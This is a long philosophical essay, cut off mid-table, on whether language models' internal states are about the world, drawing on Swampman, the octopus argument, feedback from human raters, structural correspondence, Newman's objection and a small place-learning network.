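An account of this kind can secure objectivity relative to things themselves. The frog's state is wrong about the bee even if the frog never finds out. But selection can favour only what has affected success over the history as a whole. For example, some states of the step-counting network in the ring of four cells distinguish the two cells that show 0, but training never rewarded the distinction, so on a functional account it isn't their function to tell the cells apart.

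It can also be unclear what selection favoured. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe similar states in toads, which fire in response to small, dark, moving things and have helped toads catch flies. They take these states to represent small, dark, moving things, so a state that fired at a bee would represent it correctly. Where toads live, enough small, dark, moving things are flies that responding to them helps toads catch flies. We may therefore not be able to tell from the toads' history alone whether the states represent flies or small, dark, moving things.

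### Whether content needs a history

Denson uses Donald Davidson's attack on the idea of conceptual schemes against Fazi. Davidson also devised a well-known test of the claim that content needs a history. In a story he published in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules there form an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house and talks just as he would. Davidson concluded that it means nothing by its words and has no thoughts, because it has never encountered any of the things it seems to talk about.

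Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the test to a language model. One network, *M*₁, is trained normally. Another, *M*₂, gets random connection strengths that happen to match those of *M*₁ exactly. In their view, the states of *M*₂ represent nothing. Those states have no causal links to the world, and no process of selection gave them a function, so there is no principled basis for calling some of the network's outputs successes and others failures.

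This is hard to accept if we talk about representations in order to explain what a network does. If *M*₂ gave the wrong year for a battle, its users would call that an error. An engineer could trace it to the same internal state as in *M*₁ and correct it in the same way.

One alternative bases function on the present. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole. On that view, the states of *M*₂ would have functions as soon as people used it to answer questions. This suits engineers, who usually want to know how a network does its current task. But a heart contributes to the body's ability to make audible thumps as well as to its ability to circulate blood, and Cummins's definition does not single out pumping as the heart's function. Someone has to choose which ability matters, and a network's users can do so. The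 network's states could then themselves be right or wrong about things, but only in relation to the users' purposes.

The historical account avoids that dependence on users but has an odd consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief further training would start to give the states of *M*₂ functions. But *M*₂ already answers as well as *M*₁, so training it on questions it gets right would hardly change it. Its states would go from representing nothing to representing cities and battles while the network stayed almost the same. A defender can reply that content sets the standard for whether a state succeeds or fails, and that this standard need not affect how the system currently works. A defender who says this must accept that identical networks can differ in content, which the example of the two rings did not settle.

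### The octopus and what prediction rewards

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers in place of the other.

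Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière strengthen the story by supposing that the islanders never notice the change. Even so, many people feel that the octopus's messages about coconuts mean only what the islanders read into them.

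One reply is that the octopus is indirectly connected to coconuts. People sent the messages because of coconuts they had seen, and the messages shaped the octopus's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it. A state can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which a barometer represents a coming storm although a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading.

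These replies are enough to satisfy the information condition, but as the frog showed, that condition is easy to meet. They don't explain how the octopus's states could have the function of tracking coconuts. The philosopher Patrick Butlin raised this difficulty for language models in 2021. As Millière and Buckner present it, predicting the next token doesn't look like the kind of task that could give a state a function involving the world. Training preserves whatever helps the model predict the next token, and a prediction is correct if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true.

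Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. A clever enough octopus might also form hypotheses about the kind of world that produces such messages, much as scientists did about microscopic things they could not see.

Goldstein and Levinstein's optimistic case depends heavily on this answer. They argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation: their internal states carry information, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a kind of selection. For the last condition, they compare training to evolution, since training keeps connection strengths that reduce prediction error as evolution keeps traits that increase fitness.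 Training differs in that it adjusts the connections in a direction that lowers the error, while evolution relies on random mutations. They think this difference is unimportant because either process creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

That is plausible, but it shows only that a language model's states have functions. Butlin could agree and say that their function is to help predict text. To conclude that the states are about the world, Goldstein and Levinstein also need to claim that training selects for states that track the world because tracking it helps the model predict text.

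Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more detailed argument for that claim. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from ultimate functions that it may serve by doing so. Because the same situation can be described in many ways, a network that memorised every description of each position in a board game would need much more capacity than one that computed the position and predicted the text from it. Pressure to predict efficiently therefore favours states that track the situation the text describes. They propose this tentatively, and mainly for closed domains with strict rules. Their main example is a network that was trained on records of Othello games and developed internal states that matched the board.

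However, a record of legal moves is never wrong about the board, while other text is often wrong about its subject. Many writers have repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. To predict what they write, a network needs to track what they believe, and being right about the Wall helps only with predicting other text, such as astronauts' recollections. But if hundreds of people describe a storm without copying one another, their reports agree because of the storm, so an internal state that tracked the storm would help the network predict them all.

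Training a model to predict text can select for states that track the world when the world leaves many independent traces in text, and those states could then be objective relative to things themselves. If only people's beliefs or habits of speech leave such traces, training selects for states that track those instead. It is doubtful whether training would make the unit in the review-reading network track a reviewer's real feelings, because the tone of a review already helps predict the next characters, and a paid reviewer's real feelings help with prediction only if they show somewhere in the text.

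A sceptic could still say that the storm state tracks a pattern in storm reports rather than the storm itself. Training never separates the two, just as the toad's history doesn't separate flies from small, dark, moving things. A functional theorist can answer that the storm explains why the pattern exists. This is a reason to think the state is about the storm, but it isn't proof.

### Whether training on accuracy brings in the world

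Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on the further training that developers usually give a model after it has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful, harmless and honest. In a simplified example, human judges choose the more truthful answer from each pair, and the training program adjusts the model's connections to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help the model to answer truthfully persist because they carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking the facts therefore becomes the function of these states, even if the model still makes things up from time to time.

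The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a marginal procedure could hardly make a model's states about something, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system needn't be impressive to have states that are about something, as many simple organisms do, and that a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success. This seems right, provided that the training does introduce a standard that concerns the world.

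The training program receives only the judges' choices, not the facts. Suppose the judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one 950 times. A model that tracked the truth perfectly would agree with them 950 times, while one that tracked their preferences could agree all 1,000 times. The effect of training depends on why the judges chose the less truthful answer in the other 50 cases.

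If tired judges clicked the wrong button at random, nothing about the answers predicts their mistakes, so the model can do no better than to track the truth. But if the 50 pairs concern popular myths, or if a confident tone persuaded the judges, the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, and training rewards it for learning what persuades judges. The judges' beliefs are also part of the world, but on a question about the Great Wall they are only evidence of what is true of the Wall.

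Even where the mistakes are random, someone could say that the model tracks what judges take to be true, which agrees with the truth wherever a pattern exists. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about pinning down content this exactly, because they see theories of content as scientific theories that have to explain things. That may be fair for toads, since "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" explain what a toad eats equally well. But for language models the exact content matters, because choosing between truth and apparent truth means choosing between the two senses of "objective".

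A better defence is that the judges are trying to reward truth. If a geography teacher marks "Sydney" correct as the capital of Australia, a pupil who learned that answer is still wrong about Australia. Similarly, a judge's mistake would count as a fault in the training, not as part of its standard. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions might determine the functions of some artificial systems. If intentions can do this, a model's states could be wrong about the world even where every judge shares the same misconception.

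The comparison with the pupil is imperfect because the pupil could think about Australia before the test, whereas the judges' marks are supposed to give the model's states their content. The defence also makes that content depend on people's purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't object to content depending on people. They distinguish *how* a state came to have content from *whether* it has any, and human thoughts about uranium also depend on other people.

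Coelho Mollo and Millière returned to the argument in a later post on the Brains Blog, where a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked what separates a language model from a PID controller, the kind of device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. People adjust both and judge whether they succeed. But whoever tunes an oven controller can check a thermometer, whose reading depends on the temperature. Developers can likewise replace the human judge with an automatic check, and the kinds of check differ in what their verdicts depend on:

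- *An answer key* is more text. Every mistake in it is consistent, so a model can learn the mistakes along with the truths.
- *Tests of a computer program* run the program, so the verdict depends on what it really does, but only for the inputs that the tests try. A program that merely stored the right outputs for those inputs would also pass.
- *A proof checker* accepts a formal proof only if each step follows the rules. If the checker works properly, its verdict and the validity of the proof cannot come apart. But the whole proof is in front of the checker, so there is no hidden source to be wrong about, as there is with a coconut or a city.
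- *A robot's sensor* can report whether the robot has picked up a cup. The verdict depends on the cup as long as nothing fools the sensor.

Each of these verdicts reaches the training program as a signal, so each adds another layer of appearances. The same is true in nature, where a fly affects a frog's survival only through what it does to the frog's body. An intermediate layer does no harm as long as different facts would have produced a different verdict. It matters when a model can get the verdict without the fact, as with the fake apricot in *Environmental goals*, because training then favours whatever produces the verdict. Within one model, training on accuracy can therefore supply, for some subjects but not others, a standard that depends on the world.

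It also follows that giving a model a camera or a body is not enough to make its states about the world. A camera gives the model more appearances, but it doesn't change what counts as success, as training on the results of actions can. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions. Because its success depends on the match, Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything else. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that a robot can carry out, but no one trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds. In their view, the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about. RT-2 is different because its training on robotic control shapes the model that chooses the robot's actions.

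In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the states of language models may have "alien" contents. A state might track a feature that matters for prediction or reward but matches no human concept. Such a state could be objective relative to things themselves, even though a probe trained on human labels would capture it only roughly.

### Inherited reference

Many philosophers ask about the words a model produces instead of its internal states. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name can refer to someone because a chain of use links it to an original naming. Someone who knows only that Feynman was "a physicist or something" still refers to him when they use the name, because they got it from others who used it for him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. On this view, if a model counts as a member of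 our linguistic community, its word "Feynman" can refer to Feynman however little information it has about him.

Kripke added a condition, however. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. To continue it, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Gary Ostertag objects that language models may be unable to form such an intention. Millière and Buckner describe several answers:

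- Steffen Koch argues that the design of a language model does the work of the intention. Developers build the model to reproduce patterns of use, and this keeps later uses in line with earlier ones.
- Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. Children pass names on competently, and people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, so mechanical repetition may be sufficient.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies such as libraries, whose texts get their meaning from the people who wrote them.
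- Emma Borg holds that a model's words have their standard meanings because their use defers to the community's, although the model has no original thoughts of its own.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that outputs without intentions behind them have no meaning. The same words can express different things on different occasions, and only the speaker's intention settles which. In "I'll meet you at the bank", for example, "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The paper extends this point from ambiguous words to language in general.

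This objection is stronger against some of the answers than others. Borg's account concerns the standing meanings of expressions, which the community can fix independently of the model, so it doesn't have to explain what a particular use of "bank" means. The surrounding text would often settle that for a reader, but a defender of intentions can say that this text is evidence of what a speaker meant, and that here there may be no speaker.

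New names are harder to explain by inheritance. A language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for one of its parts, so there is no earlier use of the name for the model to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour, and that a model with beliefs and intentions could introduce a name as a person does. Pepp suggests that the model may need only a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind.

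If inherited reference works, it makes a model's *sentences* true or false depending on how the world is, but it doesn't do the same for the model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who knows no French and recites French sentences by sound. Whether the person's words mean anything is a separate question from whether the person has beliefs. Similarly, a model's word "Paris" might refer to Paris even if the state that produced it only tracked a pattern in text. Pepp's suggestion about new names is an exception, because an ability to have something in mind would have to come from something inside the model.

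### What a language model is a model of

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, takes the word "model" literally and asks what language models represent in the way that scientific models and city maps do. Ruyant distinguishes three accounts of what makes a model represent its target: similarity to the target, the user's intentions, and norms of appropriate use. Inaccurate maps are a problem for the similarity account, because an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Misuse is a problem for the intention account, because someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon doesn't turn it into a bad map of Brussels. The norm account allows for both inaccuracy and misuse, because norms can determine which city a map represents without guaranteeing that the map is accurate, and users can break them.

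Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers construct, and does not directly represent the world. The makers remove duplicated passages, texts that contain blacklisted words, and texts that an automatic filter rates as low quality, partly by how little they resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later training favours answers that get high scores from a reward model, a separate program that predicts how people would rate them. On this account, the finished model mostly produces fictitious members of the class, and a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user's imagination plays a central part.

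A language model receives and produces text, so this account supports at most objectivity relative to appearances. But the account concerns what the whole model represents to its users, and some of the model's internal states could still represent other things. For example, a statistical model of newspaper headlines might have a variable that tracks rainfall, because rain affects what newspapers print.

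The disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is about what makes a text appropriate. If the makers' norms require an answer about the Great Wall to be true, then which answers are appropriate depends partly on the Wall itself, and the states that training selected for producing those answers are subject to a standard that depends on the world. But if an appropriate answer is simply one that raters would approve, a widely shared myth is as appropriate as a fact.

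## Whether matching the structure of the world is enough

A street map represents a city partly because its marks are arranged like the streets. Some philosophers think internal states can represent things in the same way, through relations among the states that match relations among the things. The idea is appealing for language models because researchers have found matches between the states of models trained on text and the layout of places, dates and colours. But matches are easy to find, and a model's states could match the world without being about it.

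### What a structural correspondence is

A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among items outside. Let *V* be a relation among the states and *H* a relation among the items. The two correspond if some function *f* assigns an item to each state so that, for any two states *a* and *b*,

*V*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

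The two relations can be of different kinds. On a family tree, for example, a line down the page mirrors parenthood.

The best-known biological example comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly when the rat is in one place, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite each other. So *f* pairs each cell with its place, *V* is "strongly excites" and *H* is "is next to". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes models of route planning in which the network runs "offline", without following the rat's current position, and uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If the cell for the nest excites the cell for the corner, which excites the cell for the food, the network can find the route through the corner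 before the rat moves.

In *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), a review of work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Camp questioned whether this makes the cells a map. Shea agreed in reply that more detail is needed before we can conclude that it does.

The function *f* may assign the same item to two states, so one internal structure can match outside structures of different sizes. The step-counting network, for example, has four states arranged in a ring, where two states are neighbours if a single step leads from one to the other. In a ring of four cells, each state maps to its own cell. In a ring of two, states 0 and 2 map to one cell and states 1 and 3 to the other. In both rings, two states are neighbours exactly when their cells are, so the match alone can't make the network's states about one ring and not the other.

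### Why a match always exists

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. For example, if someone hears notes of different pitches, the stimuli must form a series that corresponds to pitch, but the hearer can't know what the stimuli are like in themselves. Russell was answering those who held that the unperceived cause of a perception could only be an unknowable thing in itself, which Kant called a *Ding an sich*.

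The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only the structure of the world means knowing almost nothing. Any collection of things can be organised to have any given structure, as long as there are the right number of them.

Suppose a network has three states that always occur in the order *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃. We can pair them, in that order, with any three objects, such as a teapot, the Moon and Lima. "Comes before" holds for three pairs of states: (*s*₁, *s*₂), (*s*₁, *s*₃) and (*s*₂, *s*₃). We can then define a relation *R* that holds only for (teapot, Moon), (teapot, Lima) and (Moon, Lima). One state comes before another exactly when *R* holds between their objects, so this is a structural correspondence, even though we used no facts about teapots, the Moon or Lima to construct it. The same construction works for the other five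 ways of pairing the states with these objects, and for any number of states, as long as there are at least as many objects.

The claim that the world has a certain structure under *some* relation means only that the world contains enough things. If matching structure were enough for representation, any network would represent any large enough collection of objects. It could also never misrepresent them, because if the order of its states changed, we could define another relation on the objects to fit.

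### Whether only some relations count

Requiring a real relation to be more than a list of pairs would rule out *R*, but Newman, who called such relations "fictitious", showed that excluding them isn't enough. If we pair the states with the three objects in alphabetical order (Lima, Moon, teapot), the relation "has a name earlier in the alphabet than" gives a match without any list.

Restricting the relations further, to the natural ones that matter in physics, still allows a match. Size is a natural relation, and it puts the objects in the order teapot, Lima, Moon, so we can get a match by choosing a different pairing. Newman thought that Russell's defenders would have to call some relations "important" and others "trivial", with no way to tell which were which if they knew only which things each relation held between.

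Another version of the reply appeals to laws of nature. It strengthens structural claims with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", which is meant to avoid restricting which relations count. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this proposal in effect still needs that restriction.

A researcher who studies a network is better placed than Russell's perceiver, because the researcher can examine both the network's states and the things in the world they are compared with. Newman allowed that a statement about structure is informative if it concerns a definite relation, given in advance. Suppose a researcher decides beforehand to match each of ten towns with the state that occurs when a text mentions it, and then compares the order of the states with the order of the towns along a railway line. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders matches,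 or two if the line can run in either direction, so a match would be a real discovery.

However, fitting a probe can reintroduce the freedom to match an arbitrary structure. A linear probe that reads 4,000 numbers has 4,000 adjustable weights for latitude and another 4,000 for longitude, so it can usually be fitted to place 4,000 cities anywhere we like, even at random. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on cities they left out when fitting it.

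Even an informative match leaves open which things a state is about. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the dispute. On the first, Russell's structural knowledge is only knowledge of how many things there are. On the second, it is substantial knowledge of how things are related, but not of which things they are. The second reading may be enough for someone who wants to know how much people can learn about the world, but it is less help in determining what a state is about, because that requires knowing which things the state concerns.

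Some words may be exceptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the relations between "and" and other expressions fully capture its meaning, so a model that learned those relations would have learned the word's full meaning. But unlike "Lima", "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world.

### What using the match adds

Most philosophers who appeal to structural correspondence also require exploitation, which means that the system must use the correspondence and depend on it for success. As Lee and Calder put it in a passage Williams quotes, the system performs some task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. For the rat, the task might be to reach food by a short route. If the connections among its place cells matched the layout of the maze less well, the rat would take worse routes.

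Williams divides the requirement into two questions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the relation among the states. The shades of nerve cells might happen to match some pattern outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the match helps to explain why the system succeeds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain responds to the distances between its patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches its food.

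Whether a network relies on matching the structure of the world depends on its task, as the step-counting network in the ring of four cells shows. Suppose an engineer rewires the network to alternate between states 0 and 1, so that it never reaches states 2 and 3. Its structure no longer matches the four cells, but its predictions remain perfect because they only ever depended on whether the count was odd or even. The network therefore never used the match with the four cells to make its predictions. Suppose the task is instead to stop at the cell opposite the starting point, where there is food. The original network can learn to stop at state 2, but the rewired one can't tell the opposite cell from the starting cell because both show the same number, so success at this task depends on the match with the four cells.

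So a structural match alone supports at most objectivity relative to appearances, and only if the match is stable and the states help to predict further inputs. If the system also exploits the match to perform a task, the task sets a standard by which the states can be wrong. When the task is only to predict inputs, the states may still be wrong only about appearances, as they are in the predicting network. When success depends on where the food is, the states can be wrong about the ring itself.

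Artiga (2026) doubts that the concept of structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the theoretical role that recent authors give it. One could also ask what structure adds once the task has set the standard for success. It seems to let the rat work out a route it has never taken, which a separate response to each place would not allow.

### Two rival explanations

When researchers find a match between a language model's states and something in the world, Williams sees two other explanations besides the model representing it. The match may be a coincidence, which is a serious possibility because matches are so easy to find, but is less likely if the researchers fixed the pairing and the relation beforehand. Or the states may match some other structure that itself matches the world, with the model exploiting only its match to that intermediate structure. For a model trained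 on text, the obvious candidate is patterns in how people use words. For example, "red" may occur near "orange" more often than near "green", so a model could reproduce the arrangement of the colours by tracking the words alone.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) considerably strengthens this second rival explanation. It attributes the circles, curves and maps that models form for words about times and places to a single regularity: how often two of these words occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times or places are.

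The months of the year show how this can work. Suppose how often two months' names occur together depends only on the gap between the months, counted the shorter way round the year, and falls smoothly as the gap grows. The table of these counts then has the same pattern whichever month we start from, so we can break it down into waves that run round the year. The slowest wave is the strongest, and its cosine and sine give each month two coordinates: (1, 0) for January, (0, 1) for April, (−1, 0) for July and (0, −1) for October. The other months fall between these, forming a circle. A network that compresses the counts can therefore arrange the months in a circle using only the information about the seasons that the counts contain. The paper proves its results for word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that assigns one vector to each word, and finds that the predictions carry over to larger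 language models.

This explains well where the match comes from, but not which match a model exploits. A rat's place cells presumably get their connections through its senses, but they can still be about places if the rat's success depends on places.

The second rival also applies to systems trained on more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do over their lifetimes, and a network trained to predict the recordings. The recordings would contain much more of the world's structure than text does, but the network's states might still match the world only because the recordings it learned to predict do.

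### How a text-only system's success could depend on the world

For causal sensitivity, Williams cites experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models name capitals. After an example about France, the models had to name the capital of Poland. In certain layers, a model added a particular vector to its internal state, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to push the model towards their capitals, for example from "China" to "Beijing". The intervention often raised the capital's rank without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model works out the difference between its states for France and Paris and applies it to Poland. If so, its processing responds to a relation between states.

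Success relevance is harder to establish, because a text-only model seems to have no tasks outside text. This is the worry behind the octopus argument. Williams answers that we can describe the same text-based task both as predicting likely words and as answering questions about the world.

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most keep writing "Warsaw". A model trained before the move still outputs "Warsaw" too. This is correct if its task is to produce the most likely next word, but wrong if its task is to name the capital, even though neither the model nor the text it receives has changed. An internal state that became wrong because the capital moved would be objective relative to things themselves.

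Williams decides between the two descriptions by looking at what made the model's behaviour persist during training. Initial training on text gives the model only the task of producing likely words. But Williams argues, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that further training on human ratings can add the task of answering truthfully.

However, ratings depend on what the raters believe, so the problem of judges' mistakes returns. If Poland moved its capital and developers retrained the model before the raters found out, training would reinforce "Warsaw". Naming the real capital would then be the model's task only if something besides the ratings, such as the raters' aim of rewarding truth, determined what the task was.

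### How an experiment could separate the two matches

Knowing a model's overall task doesn't tell us which match it exploits. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Williams allows that a model trained only to predict text might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For instance, it might continue a story about someone who is bad at geography by starting from the right answer and then moving away from it. But it might equally rely on word patterns throughout.

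Williams proposes to find out by altering the model's states. The real pairs of countries and capitals differ in places from the word patterns in text, which probably link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the states at one layer to fit the real pairs more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the word patterns more closely. The adjustment that improves performance more would indicate which match the model exploits. Performance has to be measured on the model's own task, which is producing likely words for a model trained only on text, and giving true answers for one with suitable further training.

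The closest experiment that Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who used probes to find directions in two language models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activity away from a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams argues that because neither model was trained on human ratings, the researchers should have measured success by how likely the answers were in text, not by whether they were true. Williams also objects that they altered only the match with real geography and made no comparison with word patterns.

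Counts of which words occur together are a weak rival, though. "The capital of Australia is" is presumably followed by "Canberra" far more often than by "Sydney". Most people who write such sentences get the capital right, so a model that exploited this pattern would also do better with states that fit the real capitals.

A harder test would use several kinds of text. Suppose a researcher changes the state that seems to record Poland's capital from Warsaw to Kraków. If the model uses that state whenever it writes about the capital, an atlas entry should now give Kraków, and a teacher in a story should mark "Warsaw" wrong. If the model instead used separate word patterns for atlases and stories, we wouldn't expect both to change. Seeing both change would be good evidence that the model has a single record of which city is the capital and uses it across contexts. But a mistake that nearly all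 writers shared would also appear in both the atlas and the teacher's marking, so the record might still be of what people believe the capital is.

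## A small network that learned places

Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, used a small simulated world to try to measure how objective a network's codes for places were. In such a world, researchers can know every fact about the surroundings and every number inside the network. Chrisley and Holland counted a way of representing something as objective if, for example, it presents that thing as able to exist when nobody perceives it. This is close to what Strawson and Gareth Evans required. They also held that objectivity comes in degrees, and that a creature typically gains some by learning its way around.

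### The grid and the network

The world is a 9 by 9 grid, and each cell gives a reading of four binary digits, such as 1001. Only 16 readings are possible, so each one occurs in about five of the 81 cells on average. A simulated walker, which always faces north, can step from a cell to any of its eight neighbours.

The network represents places as codes, each a list of five numbers. It consists of two mappings. *T* takes a place's code and a move, and produces a code for the new place. *D* takes a place's code and produces a predicted reading. If *a* is the code for the starting cell, the predicted reading after a step north and a step east is *D*(*T*(*T*(*a*, north), east)). The network has just over a hundred connections.

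Before training, the walker makes a journey of about thirty moves that starts and ends at a home cell, and stores its moves and readings. The network then starts from an arbitrary code for home, combines it with the first move to get a code for the next cell, predicts the reading there, and repeats the process with the new code and the next move. Training on the stored readings continues until the network predicts the whole route correctly, which took about 16,000 passes on average. Nothing in the training marks when the walker has returned to a cell it visited earlier.

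Chrisley and Holland never let the network use the current reading as an input, so it had to keep track of its position through its own codes. They discuss the objection that people and animals mostly find their way by looking at where they are. In reply, they imagine a speaker who leaves a lecture theatre in Skövde, Sweden, during a break, while the audience redecorates it to look like a familiar one in Brighton. The returning speaker would wonder why the room had changed, but wouldn't conclude that they were in Brighton. People also recognise a room after someone has moved the projector. They must therefore use how a place connects to other places, as well as how it looks, to tell where they are.

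### One code for one place

A network could predict a whole route by giving each stage of the journey its own code, as if it had memorised a list. Chrisley and Holland call its code for a place *systematic* if it meets two requirements:

- The network uses the same code for the place whenever the walker is there, however it got there.
- The network doesn't use that code for any other place.

Both are matters of degree, and codes count as the same if they work in nearly the same way.

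In 1993 Chrisley reported that the network often developed matching codes for both visits to a cell where a route crossed itself. This allowed it to predict readings along paths the walker had never taken. If the walker had gone north after its first visit and east after its second, the code from either visit could predict the readings both to the north and to the east. The network seemed to have learned that both visits were to the same place.

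Holland's master's thesis (1994) cast doubt on this. He reliably reproduced the matching codes, but he also found that codes converged for different places that gave the same reading. A network of this kind tends to need similar codes to produce similar outputs, so codes for the reading 1001 converge whether or not they come from the same cell. At least some of the convergence Chrisley observed might therefore be a by-product of matching readings. A code that reflects only the current reading is steady, but it doesn't distinguish between places that share that reading and lead to different ones.

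Chrisley was interested in contents that are not fully objective. *Non-conceptual psychological explanation* (Chrisley, 1996) uses the same network to illustrate non-conceptual content, roughly the kind a creature can have without the concepts needed to state it. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that the maps mammals use to navigate also have this kind of content.

### Measuring whether two codes work alike

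The obvious way to compare two codes is to measure the distance between them as points in a space of five dimensions. But the network can magnify a small difference between codes or ignore a large one. Chrisley and Holland therefore compared the predictions that codes lead to, which they called *functional equivalence*. One version is

*F*(*a*, *b*) = −½ [ ‖*D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*)‖ + ⅛ Σₘ ‖*D*(*T*(*a*, *m*)) − *D*(*T*(*b*, *m*))‖ ],

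where *m* runs through the eight moves and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two predicted readings. The predicted readings for the current cell count for half, and those for its eight neighbours make up the other half. The score is zero if all the predictions agree, and negative otherwise. A simpler version gives the percentage of the eight neighbouring readings on which the two codes agree.

An example from one trained network shows the two kinds of comparison coming apart:

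| | Distance between codes | Neighbouring readings predicted alike | Binary digits predicted alike | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.87 | 62.5% | 87.5% | −1.056 |
| Second pair | 0.74 | 50% | 84.38% | −1.517 |

The second pair is closer together but agrees less, though the margin is small. It agrees on four readings out of eight (50%) and the first pair on five (62.5%), and the pairs differ by a single binary digit out of 32. The example also can't be traced to particular cells, because Chrisley and Holland attribute one of the codes to the 33rd move of a route that, as printed, returns home after 29.

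Two codes can be functionally equivalent even if both produce the same wrong predictions. The network's predictions were correct along its route because training continued until it predicted the readings there.

*Systematicity* is then the average functional equivalence of codes for the same place minus the average for codes for different places. Chrisley and Holland calculated it for two cells, *A* and *B*, that both read 1001 but have different surroundings. A step north from one leads to 0100, and from the other to 1111. The readings to the east, south and west also differ. Every route visited each cell four times, so each cell had four codes. Four codes make six pairs, which gives 12 comparisons within places, and there are 16 comparisons between them. The definition therefore amounts to

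*S* = (1/12) Σ_{*i*<*j*} [*F*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*) + *F*(*bᵢ*, *bⱼ*)] − (1/16) Σ_{*i*,*j*} *F*(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*).

A network with perfectly systematic codes for two places that share no neighbouring readings would score 100% on the percentage version. A network that used one code for everything would score zero, because its codes for different places would match as closely as its codes for the same place.

The formula in the paper doesn't match this definition. It divides the sum for both cells by 6 instead of 12, which doubles the first average, and it compares each code with itself. The network with one code for everything would then score 2,000/6 − 100, or about 233%. No percentage score could fall below about 33%, because the comparisons of codes with themselves alone add 800/6, or about 133%, to the first average, and the second average is at most 100%. Yet Chrisley and Holland report negative scores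 for some routes, and the scale of their percentage graph begins at −5. They presumably calculated the averages they describe in words and made the error only in the printed formula.

### Seven routes through the same cells

The journeys a network learns from could affect whether it develops systematic codes. Chrisley and Holland expected a systematic code to develop only where it helped the network reduce its errors. To test this, they designed seven routes that differed in how the walker entered and left *A* and *B*, and trained the network on each.

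There were two main reasons for these predictions. If the walker always enters a cell by the same move, *T* has similar inputs each time and tends to produce similar codes. If the walker leaves in several directions, the codes have to support predictions about several neighbours, which differ between *A* and *B*. But if it always leaves *A* to the north and *B* to the east, a single code can serve for both, because the network never has to use it to predict what lies north of *B* or east of *A*.

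| Ways in | Ways out | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
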